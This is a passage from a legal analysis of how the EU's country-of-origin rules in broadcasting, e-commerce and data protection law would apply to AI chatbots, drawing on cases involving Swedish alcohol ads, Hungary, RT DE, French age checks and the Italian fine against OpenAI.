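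The wording also creates two problems. A state can start talks with the broadcaster's home state if its own rule is "more detailed", but it can take measures against the broadcaster only if the rule is "stricter". It is also unclear how a state can show that a company moved "in order to" avoid a rule without proving the company's intent. Presumably the state can rely on outward circumstances, such as those the Dutch regulator collected about TV10, and does not need the company's internal documents.

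### Sweden's alcohol advertising ban

Sweden has banned alcohol advertising on television since 1979, but channels based in Britain showed alcohol ads to Swedish viewers. These ads were worth about 25 million euros a year, according to Dramstad (2018) in *Alcohol actually*. Dramstad worked for IOGT-NTO, the Swedish temperance organization whose complaint started the case.

IOGT-NTO complained in 2011 about alcohol ads on UK-based channels. The Swedish media authority asked its British counterpart, Ofcom, to put pressure on the broadcasters, who ignored the request. EUCAM's *Sweden cannot stop alcohol ads on UK based channels* (2018) identifies them as Viasat, which ran TV3, TV6 and TV8, and the Discovery-owned SBS, which ran Kanal 5 and Kanal 9. On October 31, 2017, Swedish authorities notified the Commission that they wanted to take measures, possibly including fines, against the companies,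 EUCAM reported at the time.

The Commission refused Sweden's request on January 31, 2018, in its first decision under Article 4. It held that Sweden had to prove that the broadcasters had settled in Britain to circumvent the ban, and that Sweden had not done so. It also cited the Court's case law that a company may establish itself in one member state and earn its revenue in another, as Yakovleva explains in a 2018 legal note on the decision.

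Sweden met the other main requirements fairly easily. Its total ban on alcohol advertising was stricter than having no ban, and the channels mainly targeted Swedish audiences. Proving why the companies had moved to London decades earlier was harder. EUCAM recounts that TV3 was set up abroad so that advertisers could use commercial breaks in the middle of programs and advertise during children's shows, both of which local law prohibited. This suggests that TV3 was forum shopping, but to avoid these restrictions rather than the alcohol ban. A company that moves to avoid limits on advertising breaks might discover only later that it can also sell alcohol advertising.

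The Commission decided the case before the 2018 revision of the directive relaxed the standard of proof. Sweden might have a stronger case under the current wording, but it would still need evidence linking the move to its advertising rules.

### Hungary and RTL

The first known test of the new wording came from Hungary. CLT-UFA, a broadcaster based in Luxembourg, runs the television channel RTL Kettő and the on-demand service RTL+, both aimed mainly at Hungarians. In February and March 2023, the Hungarian media authority, NMHH, asked Luxembourg's regulator, ALIA, to take action against the two services (ALIA, 2025). NMHH was dissatisfied with ALIA's decisions and later asked it to reconsider them.

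On January 9, 2026, NMHH notified the Commission that it intended to act itself. *European Commission reaffirms country-of-origin principle* (Lacourt, 2026) describes NMHH's case. NMHH had received 26 complaints about programs shown in 2022 and 2023. It proposed penalties totaling 1,050,000 forints, which it converted to about 2,650 euros, or roughly 100 euros per complaint. It also wanted CLT-UFA to display a notice on its channels admitting it had broken Hungarian law. NMHH argued that the company had settled in Luxembourg to avoid Hungary's stricter rules on human dignity, the protection of minors and incitement to hatred.

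The European Board for Media Services (Media Board, 2026) gave its opinion on March 18. It agreed that both services were wholly or mostly directed at Hungary, but found that Hungary had not shown that its rules were stricter in the areas the directive covers. The board therefore did not examine why CLT-UFA was in Luxembourg, since that would matter only if there were stricter rules to circumvent.

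The Commission reached the same result on May 8. It accepted that the Hungarian rules could be considered more specific than Luxembourg's, but not that they were stricter. A rule is stricter if it prohibits something that the other country allows, or requires something that the other country doesn't. If both countries ban programs that violate human dignity and Hungary's rule only adds a list of examples, a broadcaster gains no freedom by moving to Luxembourg.

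The distinction is less clear in practice than in this example. Two countries may both prohibit showing children harmful content, but one may let the regulator decide the broadcasting hours while the other sets them by law. The second rule is more specific, and for a violent film shown at 9 p.m. it may also be stricter. ERGA's 2016 report mentions Hungary's age ratings and detailed rules on broadcasting hours as examples of how countries differ in protecting minors. Comparing the two statutes may not be enough to decide whether such a rule is stricter, because one has to compare how both countries would treat the same program.

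Unlike the board, the Commission also examined CLT-UFA's reasons for being in Luxembourg. NMHH pointed out that RTL had transferred its channel licenses around the time Hungary began enforcing the relevant provisions, and argued that it could prove circumvention by "logical deduction". The Commission replied that Hungary had not shown a direct connection between the two events. It confirmed that a state does not have to prove a broadcaster's subjective intent, but held that the state still needs objective evidence and that NMHH had relied mostly on assumptions.

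NMHH had also argued that a broadcaster runs less risk in Luxembourg because Hungary enforces its rules more actively and imposes higher fines. This fits the description of forum shopping that many regulators gave ERGA, which included moves to avoid an active regulator. But Article 4 covers only the circumvention of stricter rules, so it does not apply to a company that moves to a country with identical rules, even if the company moved because the regulator there is inactive.

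The remedy for poor enforcement targets the home state, not the broadcaster. Cole and Etteldorf point out in *Future regulation of cross-border audiovisual content dissemination* that Article 4 also obliges each member state to ensure that its own providers effectively comply with the directive, and they suggest that the Commission could hold a negligent home state to this duty. For an AI company choosing a European base, the regulator's budget and habits could matter as much as the law it enforces.

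### RT DE's Serbian license

Like the EU directive, the European Convention on Transfrontier Television has an origin rule. The Council of Europe, a separate organization with more member countries than the EU, adopted the convention in 1989. Countries that have ratified it may not restrict the retransmission of each other's channels if the programs comply with the convention. Germany and Serbia are both parties, so a channel licensed in Serbia could claim access to German viewers even though Serbia is outside the EU.

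RT DE, the German-language service of the Russian state broadcaster RT, tried to broadcast to Germany under a foreign license. German law bars state-controlled broadcasters from holding a license. In 2021 RT applied in Luxembourg, which turned it down in August because the operation and much of its staff were in Berlin, which gave Germany jurisdiction. RT DE then obtained a license in Serbia and began broadcasting by satellite on December 16, 2021. The satellite operator Eutelsat removed the channel within a week, after the regulator in Berlin intervened.

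On February 2, 2022, the German regulators' joint licensing commission banned the channel, including its online stream and apps. It held that the real broadcaster was RT DE Productions, a Berlin company with no German license. RT maintained that the Berlin company only produced programs for its parent in Moscow, which held the Serbian license. A month later, the EU's sanctions against RT made the dispute largely irrelevant.

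RT's motive is easier to infer than the broadcasters' motives in the Swedish and Hungarian cases, because RT looked for a license in one country after another while its German operation stayed in Berlin. But the German regulators did not need to prove why RT had gone to Serbia. They only had to show which company was responsible for the channel and where that company worked. This approach stops forum shopping much more quickly than Article 4, but it does not work against a broadcaster that moves its managers and editors along with its paperwork.

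### Is the procedure too hard to use?

Dramstad thinks they did, but he writes that proving what a company was thinking decades ago "borders on the impossible". The Swedish case took about seven years from complaint to refusal. He also points out that countries such as Ireland already received many foreign channels before they adopted strict rules on alcohol marketing, so those channels cannot have moved abroad to avoid those rules. The 2018 revision did not solve the problem of proof, because the state must still show that the broadcaster established itself abroad to circumvent the rules. Cole and Etteldorf expected circumvention to remain difficult to prove even under the new wording.

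The opposite view is that the procedure should be difficult. If a foreign audience and a stricter rule were enough to satisfy it, any government could apply its own law to a channel made for its citizens but based elsewhere, and broadcasters would again have to follow the rules of each country they served. ALIA welcomed the decision against Hungary because it let companies in Luxembourg keep relying on a stable and predictable framework, even when most of their viewers were in another country. Luxembourg benefits from this arrangement, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

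A receiving state's stricter rules may also violate people's rights. In April 2026 the Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken EU law by restricting content about homosexuality and gender reassignment, including in audiovisual media, as EU4GlobalOrder's *Commission v Hungary (Valeur de l'Union)* (2026) reports. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Commission also considers Hungary in breach of the directive's rules on the independence of its media regulator. Neither dispute concerned the rules that NMHH invoked against CLT-UFA, and Article 4 already requires a state's stricter rules to comply with EU law. But the same government could use an easier procedure against foreign channels before the courts decided whether its rules were lawful. A chatbot would face this problem with Request B, in which a user asks about same-sex relationships in a country that restricts the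 subject.

Sweden's case supports the criticism more strongly than Hungary's. Hungary lost because it could show neither a stricter rule nor a connection between that rule and the move, and an easier standard of proof would have helped only with the connection. Sweden had a clear public health rule, which channels aimed at its population ignored, but it lost because it could not prove why the companies had moved. Sweden's case was decided under the old wording, and neither refusal shows how the Commission would treat a clearly stricter rule under the new wording.

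A refusal also does not establish that a broadcaster moved for innocent reasons. The Commission found that Sweden and Hungary had failed to prove circumvention, but the companies may still have moved partly because of the rules. Most companies probably had several reasons, and neither a license record nor the timing of a move shows how much each one mattered.

Some regulators would prefer a system in which broadcasters' motives matter less. Many ERGA members supported the origin rule in general but suggested applying the receiving country's law to particular subjects, such as the protection of minors or certain categories of advertising. Under that approach, Sweden would have had to show only that the channels targeted Swedes and that alcohol advertising was one of those subjects. Several other members objected that the change would obstruct the free flow of media services and reduce pluralism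 in the EU.

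## Does Europe's rule for online services already cover chatbots?

Eleven years after the television directive, the EU applied the same basic idea to the internet. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 covers "information society services", meaning services that are normally paid for and are supplied at a distance, electronically and at the user's request. Lawmakers were thinking of online shops, search tools and web hosts, but a chatbot very probably fits the definition too. If it does, a chatbot company established in Ireland answers mainly to Irish law, and France or Hungary can restrict its service only under set conditions.

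### What Article 3 requires

Article 3 of the directive requires the home state to make sure its providers comply with its national rules. Other member states may not restrict those providers' services "for reasons falling within the coordinated field", so the broader that field is, the more power a receiving state gives up.

The field is very wide. It covers national requirements for starting an online service, such as a license, and for running one, including rules about the provider's behavior, the quality or content of the service, advertising, contracts and liability. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 18 September 2025* (Szpunar, 2025) sets out the full definition. A rule can fall inside the field whether a legislature wrote it for online services or for everyone. A law that made chatbots refuse certain requests, or disclose that they are artificial, would be a rule about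 content or behavior. Most model behavior norms that come from statutes would therefore fall inside the field.

The coordinated field excludes requirements for physical goods and their delivery, so the Swedish court could apply Swedish law to the labels on German cosmetics. Presumably, if a talking doll contained a chatbot, Sweden could regulate the doll as a product, but rules about what the chatbot says over the internet would fall within the coordinated field.

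The directive also entirely excludes taxation, data protection, cartels, gambling, the official work of notaries and the representation of clients in court. An annex exempts further subjects from the origin rule. *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State* (García Vidal, 2026) lists these as copyright and industrial property, the issuing of electronic money, investment funds, insurance, the freedom to choose the law of a contract, obligations in consumer contracts, the formal validity of real estate contracts, and the permissibility of unsolicited email advertising.

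One conversation with a chatbot can involve several of these subjects. If the chatbot reproduces song lyrics, its provider has to comply with each country's copyright law. If it invents a criminal record for a real person, data protection law may apply. A dispute over canceling the subscription concerns a consumer contract. But if the chatbot writes an erotic story, praises a banned organization or explains how to end a pregnancy, the national rules a government would want to enforce are mostly in the coordinated field.

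### Fewer common rules than in television

The e-Commerce Directive has far fewer common rules alongside its origin rule than the television directive does. It harmonizes parts of the law on establishment, advertising, electronic contracts, intermediary liability and dispute settlement. For example, a provider must publish its name and address and make clear which content is advertising. The directive has no common rule on what an online service may show a child or say about a religion.

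This changes what a receiving state can complain about. When Lithuania objected to Russian channels broadcasting through Sweden, it could point to a ban on incitement to hatred that Sweden also had to enforce. A government that objects to an online service may find that the home state has no such rule and was not required to act. The EU has since added common rules for some services, including video-sharing platforms, but the origin rule applies with or without them.

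A receiving state can still act against a particular service under Article 3(4), the directive's derogation. Its conditions differ from those for television:

| | Television channel | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Hatred, minors, public health, terrorism, public security | Public policy (including crime, minors, hatred and human dignity), public health, public security, consumer protection |
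| Harm | A manifest, serious and grave infringement or a serious and grave risk, usually after earlier incidents | Actual harm to one of these interests, or a serious and grave risk of it |
| Home state | A month of consultation in cases about hatred, minors or public health | The receiving state must ask it to act, and it must have done nothing or too little |
| Commission | Decision within three months in ordinary cases | Review "in the shortest possible time" |

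The measure must also be proportionate. On paper, this procedure is easier for a receiving state, which does not have to wait for a second offense and has more grounds to choose from. But the directive has no counterpart to television's anti-circumvention procedure. One recital only restates the principle, from *TV10* and the Court's other case law, that a state may act against a provider that settled abroad to evade its laws.

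### Can a receiving state pass a general law?

In 2021, Austria passed one law for all communication platforms, domestic and foreign, rather than pursuing them one at a time. The law required platforms to set up systems for reporting and checking potentially illegal content and to publish regular reports. An Austrian authority could fine them up to 10 million euros. Google, Meta and TikTok, whose European companies are in Ireland, argued that Austria could not apply the law to them.

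The derogation covers measures against "a given information society service", and an Austrian court asked whether a law about a whole category of services could qualify. In *Google Ireland* (2023), the Court of Justice held that it could not. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023) gives the reasons. Otherwise, Austria would encroach on Ireland's power to regulate Irish companies, member states would have less reason to trust each other, and platforms would be subject to different laws in different countries.

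The Court did not object to what the Austrian law required. Austria could still enforce it against Austrian platforms, which would have duties that their larger competitors in Dublin did not. If chatbots count as information society services, a French copy of California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, would likewise bind chatbot companies in Paris but not those in Dublin.

### The French age-check case

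*Google Ireland* concerned a law written for platforms and did not settle whether a country could rely on its ordinary criminal law, which applies to everyone. For example, the French ban on pornography that minors can see carries three years in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros, even if the minor clicked a button claiming to be 18. If a website still admits minors 15 days after the regulator ARCOM sends it a formal notice, ARCOM can ask a Paris court to have the site blocked and removed from search engines.

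WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates, two Prague companies that run pornographic websites, received such notices. They asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree that set out the details, arguing that France could not impose its rules on Czech companies.

The Conseil d'État referred the case to the Court of Justice together with one about roadside police checks. Coyote System, a French company, runs a driving service that passes on users' warnings about such checks. French authorities can order such services to hide the warnings in a limited area, for up to two hours if the police are testing for alcohol or drugs and up to twelve if they are looking for wanted people. Coyote was challenging its own government's rules, but they also applied to services from other member states.

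The Court's Grand Chamber decided both cases on June 16, 2026, and held that criminal law can fall within the coordinated field. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026) explains that the field in principle covers any requirement for starting or running an online service, even on matters that the directive does not harmonize. The judges relied partly on the directive's lists of exclusions, which do not mention criminal law. According to PPC Land's *EU court rules states can force age checks on foreign porn sites*, they also reasoned that if criminal law were outside the field, a state could escape the origin rule by rewriting any restriction as a crime.

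France therefore could not apply its general criminal prohibition directly to the Czech companies. But the Court treated ARCOM's notices differently because each one named a company and specified what it had to do, so it could count as a measure against a given service, as ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026) explains. García Vidal similarly says that a government may keep a general law and base an order against a foreign provider on it, but that only the order binds the provider.

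The Court also considered age checks proportionate for these websites. Since its 2018 revision, the television directive has required video-sharing platforms to protect minors, and it lists age verification as one way to do so. A receiving state may demand age verification from a platform that has not taken appropriate measures. Baker McKenzie notes that the Czech sites had only asked visitors to declare that they were adults.

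### No separate exception for children's rights

The Conseil d'État had doubted that orders against one website at a time could protect children effectively. It asked whether the rights to human dignity and the protection of children in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights could justify a general law despite the directive. According to Baker McKenzie, the Court refused to recognize an exception that the directive does not contain, and considered those rights only when deciding whether an order under the existing derogation was proportionate.

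The French court's doubt is reasonable. A teenager who meets an age check on one pornographic site can try another, and a regulator that has to build a case against each site will always be behind. But an unwritten exception would be hard to limit. Governments can present most restrictions on speech as protecting someone's rights, and Hungary defended its limits on content about homosexuality as protecting children. If invoking a fundamental right were enough to justify a general law, the origin rule would have little force in the areas where countries disagree most.

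The Court also required France, except in urgent cases, to ask the Czech Republic to act first and then notify both the Czech Republic and the Commission of what it planned. The Court left the Conseil d'État to check whether France had done this. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) points out that a provider does not have to obey a restriction that the state failed to notify.

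Sousa (2026), in *CJEU*, expects the judgment to matter beyond pornography and driving apps. Baker McKenzie thinks a very large share of national media and digital rules no longer apply to providers from other member states. The firm advises online platforms, which would benefit from that reading. However, it also expects governments to rewrite their laws so that regulators can issue individual orders.

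France had already begun to do so. On February 26, 2025, ministers issued an order applying the French age-check rules to named pornographic services. A decision of the Conseil d'État records that a Paris judge found serious doubt about the order's legality, including whether France had followed the directive's procedure, and that the government contested this on appeal. The Conseil d'État's *Pornographic websites* explains that the court decided the appeal on a different ground, refusing to suspend the age checks because the company had not shown a serious and immediate effect on its finances. *Coup dur pour Pornhub* (Musset, 2026) reports that the owner of Pornhub, YouPorn and Redtube also challenged the order, and that the Paris administrative court rejected its case on May 22, 2026. The Court of Justice gave its ruling less than a month later.

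On July 29, 2026, ARCOM announced action against 31 more sites, bringing the total to 66, according to *Sites pornographiques* (Boero, 2026). Making the same demand of 66 websites comes close to enforcing a general law, but the regulator still has to gather evidence, make a request to the home state and send a notification for each site based elsewhere in the EU. This might be less work for chatbots if a few companies have most of the users, but it would be a considerable burden for small companion apps, which are easy to start and rename.

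### Does a chatbot meet the definition?

An information society service has four elements, three of which are fairly easy to apply to an ordinary chatbot. The service is provided at a distance because the user and the company are in different places. It is electronic because the prompt and the answer travel as data. It is provided at individual request because the model answers a particular user's prompt. The individual request requirement separates online services from television, where a channel transmits the same program to everyone at once.

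Some companion chatbots complicate the last point slightly because they send messages the user did not prompt, though a user who signed up for such a companion has arguably requested them. A model that someone has downloaded and runs offline on a laptop is a clearer exception, because no company is supplying the answers at a distance, even if the download itself was an online service.

The fourth element is that the service is "normally provided for remuneration". A paid subscription qualifies, but many people use chatbots for free. The directive's recitals include services that the recipient does not pay for, such as free search tools, and in *Papasavvas* (2014) the Court held that a newspaper website funded by advertising qualified. A free chatbot with advertisements should qualify for the same reason. A free chatbot without advertisements probably qualifies too if it exists to attract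 paying customers, although the Court's decision did not cover that case. A hobbyist who puts an open-weight model on a website without charging or showing advertising may be outside the directive.

In her University of Vienna thesis, *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), Ershad Tavanadoost reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. She writes that generative AI services "may formally satisfy" the definition, but that lawmakers designed the category around companies that transmit or store other people's information, whereas a chatbot produces new text. She proposes a new legal category, "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries".

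Her objection is stronger on liability than on which country's rules apply. EU law protects a hosting company from liability for what its users upload if it neither knows of nor controls the illegal material. In Coyote's case the Court held that a company exercises control if its algorithm determines how, and in what order of priority, users' information is passed on, even if no employee reads it. A company whose model writes the answer seems even further from merely storing what users upload. But Article 3 does not require a provider to be an intermediary. An online newspaper writes its own articles and can still be an information society service, so a chatbot can lose the hosting exemption and remain under its home state's rules.

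The thesis discusses three leading rulings on what counts as an information society service, none of them about chatbots. They concerned contact lenses sold online (*Ker-Optika*, 2010), car rides (*Uber Spain*, 2017) and holiday rentals (*Airbnb Ireland*, 2019). The Court held that Airbnb's service qualified but that Uber's was essentially transport, because Uber had so much influence over the rides. An AI agent that merely finds a taxi for its user looks more like Airbnb. If its provider also set the fare and controlled the drivers, a court might treat the whole service as transport, and the origin rule would not apply.

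The plain wording of the definition strongly supports including chatbots that answer questions, but this is still an inference from rulings about other services.

### Companies with no base in the EU

The origin rule protects only services "from another Member State". A chatbot company in California or Shenzhen with no establishment in the EU has no home state under the directive for European governments to defer to. France, Poland, Hungary or any other member state could therefore apply its general criminal law to the company without asking anyone first. According to Baker McKenzie, the rule does protect companies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area.

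The e-Commerce Directive has no equivalent of the satellite criteria that gave Russian broadcasters an EU regulator, so a Californian company would need a real place of business in a member state to come under the directive's country-of-origin rule.

Outsiders are treated differently because of the other half of Article 3. France has to tolerate a Czech website because the Czech Republic has a duty to supervise it, but nobody has undertaken to supervise the Californian company on behalf of French users. France may still find it difficult to enforce its law against the company, which might have no staff or assets there, and blocking the service may be the regulator's only option. Legally, though, the company faces a destination rule in each of the twenty-seven member states, which gives a large chatbot company a good reason to set up in one of them.

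### Request A: age checks for an Irish chatbot

Suppose a company established in Dublin runs a chatbot that will write sexual role-play for anyone who claims to be an adult. Spain finds that minors are using it and wants proper age checks. A general Spanish statute banning such role-play with minors would not bind the company. Spain would need a law that lets its regulator issue orders to particular services, and the regulator would have to issue one to this service.

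Identifying the service is harder than it was for the Czech websites. The Dublin company might also sell access to its model to a business in Malta that runs a companion app. That app is a separate service with its own provider and home state, so an order against the Dublin company's chatbot would not apply to it.

Spain could easily name a legal ground for its order, because public policy includes the protection of minors. It would also have to show that the chatbot harms minors or poses a serious and grave risk of doing so. A regulator could open test accounts and record what the model writes. But a model may refuse a prompt one day and answer it the next, and the company can change the model during the case. Spain would therefore have a stronger case if it relied on many conversations and the company's own policy rather than on a single bad transcript.

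The content also matters. According to Baker McKenzie, an administrative court in Düsseldorf held that pornography poses a serious and grave risk, but that material which merely impairs minors' development does not necessarily do so. The judgment was still open to appeal. Explicit role-play would probably meet this standard even as text. A chatbot that acts as a teenager's boyfriend without becoming explicit is a harder case, although it may worry parents just as much.

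Next, the age check must be proportionate. For the Czech sites, the Court could refer to common rules that already listed age verification. Those rules apply to video-sharing platforms, and a chatbot that only exchanges text with its user is probably not one, so Spain would have to justify the check without them. The company might reply that it could instead block sexual role-play for everyone in Spain, or offer it only to users who prove their age. An order to check every user's age, including users who only want help with a tax return, would be difficult to defend.

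Before issuing the order, Spain must ask Ireland to act. If Ireland imposes age checks, Spain has no reason to continue. But Ireland might answer that its law does not require them, or take a step that Spain considers too weak. The directive sets no deadline for the home state to respond and no test for whether it has done enough. The two governments might also agree that minors need protection but disagree over whether the cutoff should be 16 or 18, as television regulators have disagreed over age ratings.

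If Ireland's response is inadequate, Spain must notify Ireland and the Commission of the order it plans, but it does not have to wait for the Commission to finish its review. In an urgent case, Spain could act first, then notify them as soon as possible and explain the urgency. Evidence that the chatbot was urging particular children to meet strangers might justify this, but a content policy that had been public for a year probably would not.

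Spanish prosecutors would have more procedural freedom, because the duty to ask and notify does not affect court proceedings or criminal investigations. The other conditions would still apply, and after *WebGroup* a general criminal prohibition cannot by itself bind a provider from another member state.

If every step succeeded, one chatbot would have to check the ages of its users in Spain, unless the Digital Services Act turned out to displace national child-protection orders of this kind. Portugal would need its own order, and Spain would need another order for the next chatbot. The company could decide that one age check for all of Europe would be cheaper than a series of disputes.

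### Request B: when the national law itself breaks EU law

Hungary is the obvious European example for Request B, the question about same-sex relationships. In 2021 it passed a law restricting minors' access to content that portrayed or promoted homosexuality or gender reassignment. The European Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice, arguing among other things that the law violated the e-Commerce Directive.

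Hungary defended the law as protection for minors, which is one of the recognized grounds for a derogation. In June 2025, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court that Hungary had offered no proof that showing the ordinary lives of gay and transgender people endangers children's healthy development. She also said the law rested on the prejudice that such lives are worth less than others. The Court ruled against Hungary in *Commission v Hungary* in April 2026.

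Even without the ruling, the origin rule would have protected a chatbot company in Dublin from the general Hungarian law. After the ruling, an individual order would not help Hungary either, because an order imposing the same restriction would rest on a law that the Court has condemned. In any case, protecting minors could not justify withholding the answer from an adult user.

The ruling also matters where the origin rule gives no protection. A company with no establishment in the EU cannot insist that Hungary leave regulation to its home state, but Hungary has to comply with the judgment, and if it repeals the restriction, every provider benefits. A chatbot company established in Budapest cannot use the origin rule against Hungary either, because Article 3 requires Hungary to make its own providers follow Hungarian law wherever in the Union their users are. Without limits on what a home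 state may restrict, a user in Vienna could have received the Hungarian version of the answer.

The origin rule and the ruling both restrain governments. Neither requires a company to answer the question, so a provider that wanted to avoid trouble in Hungary could still instruct its model not to discuss the subject.

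## What happened when OpenAI acquired a home regulator in Europe?

The e-Commerce Directive does not cover data protection, which the EU regulates through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers much of what a chatbot company does. The company needs a legal basis for training a model on personal data, must tell people how it uses their data, and must keep that data accurate, which is difficult if the model invents facts about real people. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without an establishment in the EU and gained one in Ireland in February 2024. The GDPR's text was the same before and after, so comparing the two periods isolates the effect of having a home regulator.

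### One law and one lead authority

Under the e-Commerce Directive's origin rule, a company in Dublin follows Irish law and can mostly ignore Italian law. Companies can't choose their data protection law this way, because the same text, the GDPR, applies directly in every member state. It also applies to companies outside the Union that offer goods or services to people inside it. A few details vary by country, such as the age (between 13 and 16) at which children can consent on their own to an online service's use of their data.

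The GDPR allocates enforcement among national regulators through a system called the one-stop-shop. When a company's use of data affects people in several member states, the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment becomes the lead authority, and the company deals with that authority alone. Italians keep the same rights if the lead authority is in Dublin, but the Italian regulator can no longer punish violations of those rights by itself.

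The lead authority has to share its draft decisions with the other authorities concerned, which can object. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received an objection to its draft decision about a suspended Microsoft account, revised the draft, and got the other authorities' agreement, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, makes a binding decision. In a case about WhatsApp's transparency, the board required a substantially higher fine than the DPC had proposed, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Television regulation has no equivalent procedure. Lithuania could suspend a Russian channel that Sweden was responsible for, but it had no vote on Sweden's decisions.

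The other authorities keep some powers. They can handle a case that substantially affects people only in their country, or one that the lead authority declines. If they see an urgent need to protect people's rights, they can also impose provisional measures in their own territory for up to three months.

### Italy's temporary ban

On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and last four payment card digits. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation and on March 30 ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then took ChatGPT offline there.

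*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024) sets out the regulator's original concerns. OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data and seemed to have no legal basis for training on it. Some of ChatGPT's statements about people were false. The service was meant for users over 13, but nothing kept younger children out. Because OpenAI had no EU establishment, the Garante had no lead authority to consult and could use its ordinary powers.

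On April 11 the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, and on April 28 OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven. It had published a notice about training, let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and created a form for objecting to the use of personal data or requesting its deletion. New users had to give a date of birth. Those under 13 could not open an account, and those between 13 and 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. OpenAI was still looking for a way to correct false statements about people.

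ChatGPT then returned to Italy. The Garante had demanded these tools for people in Italy, but OpenAI offered the objection and deletion form to users throughout Europe. One national authority therefore changed the product well beyond its own country.

The last two conditions took longer. OpenAI had to propose a real age check, since a child can type in a false date of birth. In September it chose Yoti, a company that examines identity documents or estimates age from a selfie. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media and agree its contents with the Garante in advance. It arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and took out advertisements in two papers, but the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not consulted it.

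### An Irish establishment and an Italian fine

OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, four days after the bug and six days before the ban. It opened a Dublin office that September. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* quotes an email telling users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland that the Irish company would now provide their service. The change took effect on February 15, 2024, and on the same day the DPC notified OpenAI that it recognized the subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

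The Garante had formally accused OpenAI of violating the GDPR less than three weeks earlier, on January 26. Other authorities investigating ChatGPT sent their files to the Irish regulator. The Garante sent it only the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished.

On November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros for violations that had already ended and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) breaks down the total. Unlawful processing of personal data accounted for 9 million euros and the failure to report the March 2023 breach for 320,000. The remaining 5.68 million, more than a third of the fine, was for not complying with the 2023 conditions in the dispute over the newspaper advertisements.

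### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On March 18, 2026, a single judge of the Court of Rome accepted the first and annulled the whole decision without considering the others (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). The judge held that the Garante had lost the power to decide the case when OpenAI gained its Irish establishment. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR, or on its argument that the Garante had not properly explained why the GDPR applied to ChatGPT from its first day.

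The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment during an investigation. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, treating it as an authoritative guide although it is not binding. Under that opinion, the new establishment brings the company into the one-stop-shop, and any pending case moves to the new lead authority. The competent authority can change until there is a final decision. The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, but on this view it should have handed the whole case over in February.

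The Garante replied that the opinion concerned continuing violations, because the board had written that the questions before it related "mainly" to these. It argued that a finished violation should stay with the authority that was competent when it happened. The judge took "mainly" as a sign that the board had not limited its opinion to continuing violations. Continuing violations raise the problem more often because a company has more time to move while they are going on.

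The Court of Rome also objected on practical grounds. If competence depended on whether a violation had ended, an authority would have to decide part of the merits before knowing whether it could hear the case, and one investigation could be split between two countries, as this one had been. The judge also found that none of the exceptions applied. A fine imposed 19 months after the original ban could hardly count as an urgent provisional measure.

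### Can a company's launch escape every authority?

The ruling took the case away from Italy, but it did not establish that Ireland could punish OpenAI for the same conduct. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment, which OpenAI did not yet have at the time of its conduct around the launch. If they are right, nobody may be able to punish violations that ended before February 2024.

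The data breach is their best example. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach after learning of it. PPC Land points out that this deadline passed before OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary. Ireland would have to punish a failure that was complete before OpenAI had any connection with the country.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm sees no such gap. It writes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the file "merely changes hands" and that the DPC will presumably deal with the alleged violations. The board's 2019 opinion gives this view some support. Under the opinion, a pending case continues before the new lead authority, and the board chose its test partly to reduce the risk that no authority would consider itself responsible. OpenAI also argued in Rome that the case belonged in Ireland, so it would be awkward for the company to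 tell an Irish court that Ireland could not hear it.

Still, the board's opinion does not bind an Irish court, just as it did not bind the Italian one, and a company may change its argument before a different regulator. The gap is a serious but untested legal possibility. So far, the launch has gone unpunished. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported in March that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

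The Garante could take the case to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such matters. In March the Garante said it could not consider an appeal until it had seen the Rome court's reasons, which came out on May 28. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment, and no appeal had become public by early December 2026. Christakis and Monga would like the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question, since a first-instance ruling in Rome does not bind courts in other member states.

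### DeepSeek has no lead authority

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is in the position OpenAI was in before February 2024. It has no establishment in the EU, so it must comply with the GDPR but can't use the one-stop-shop. According to Christakis and Monga, a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel, and each can reach its own conclusion and impose its own fine. Italy has gone furthest by banning the service, and the Cross-Border Data Forum described that ban as still in force in March 2026. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) listed DeepSeek among the companies it had supervised in an announcement of a report on its AI work, but this doesn't make it DeepSeek's lead authority.

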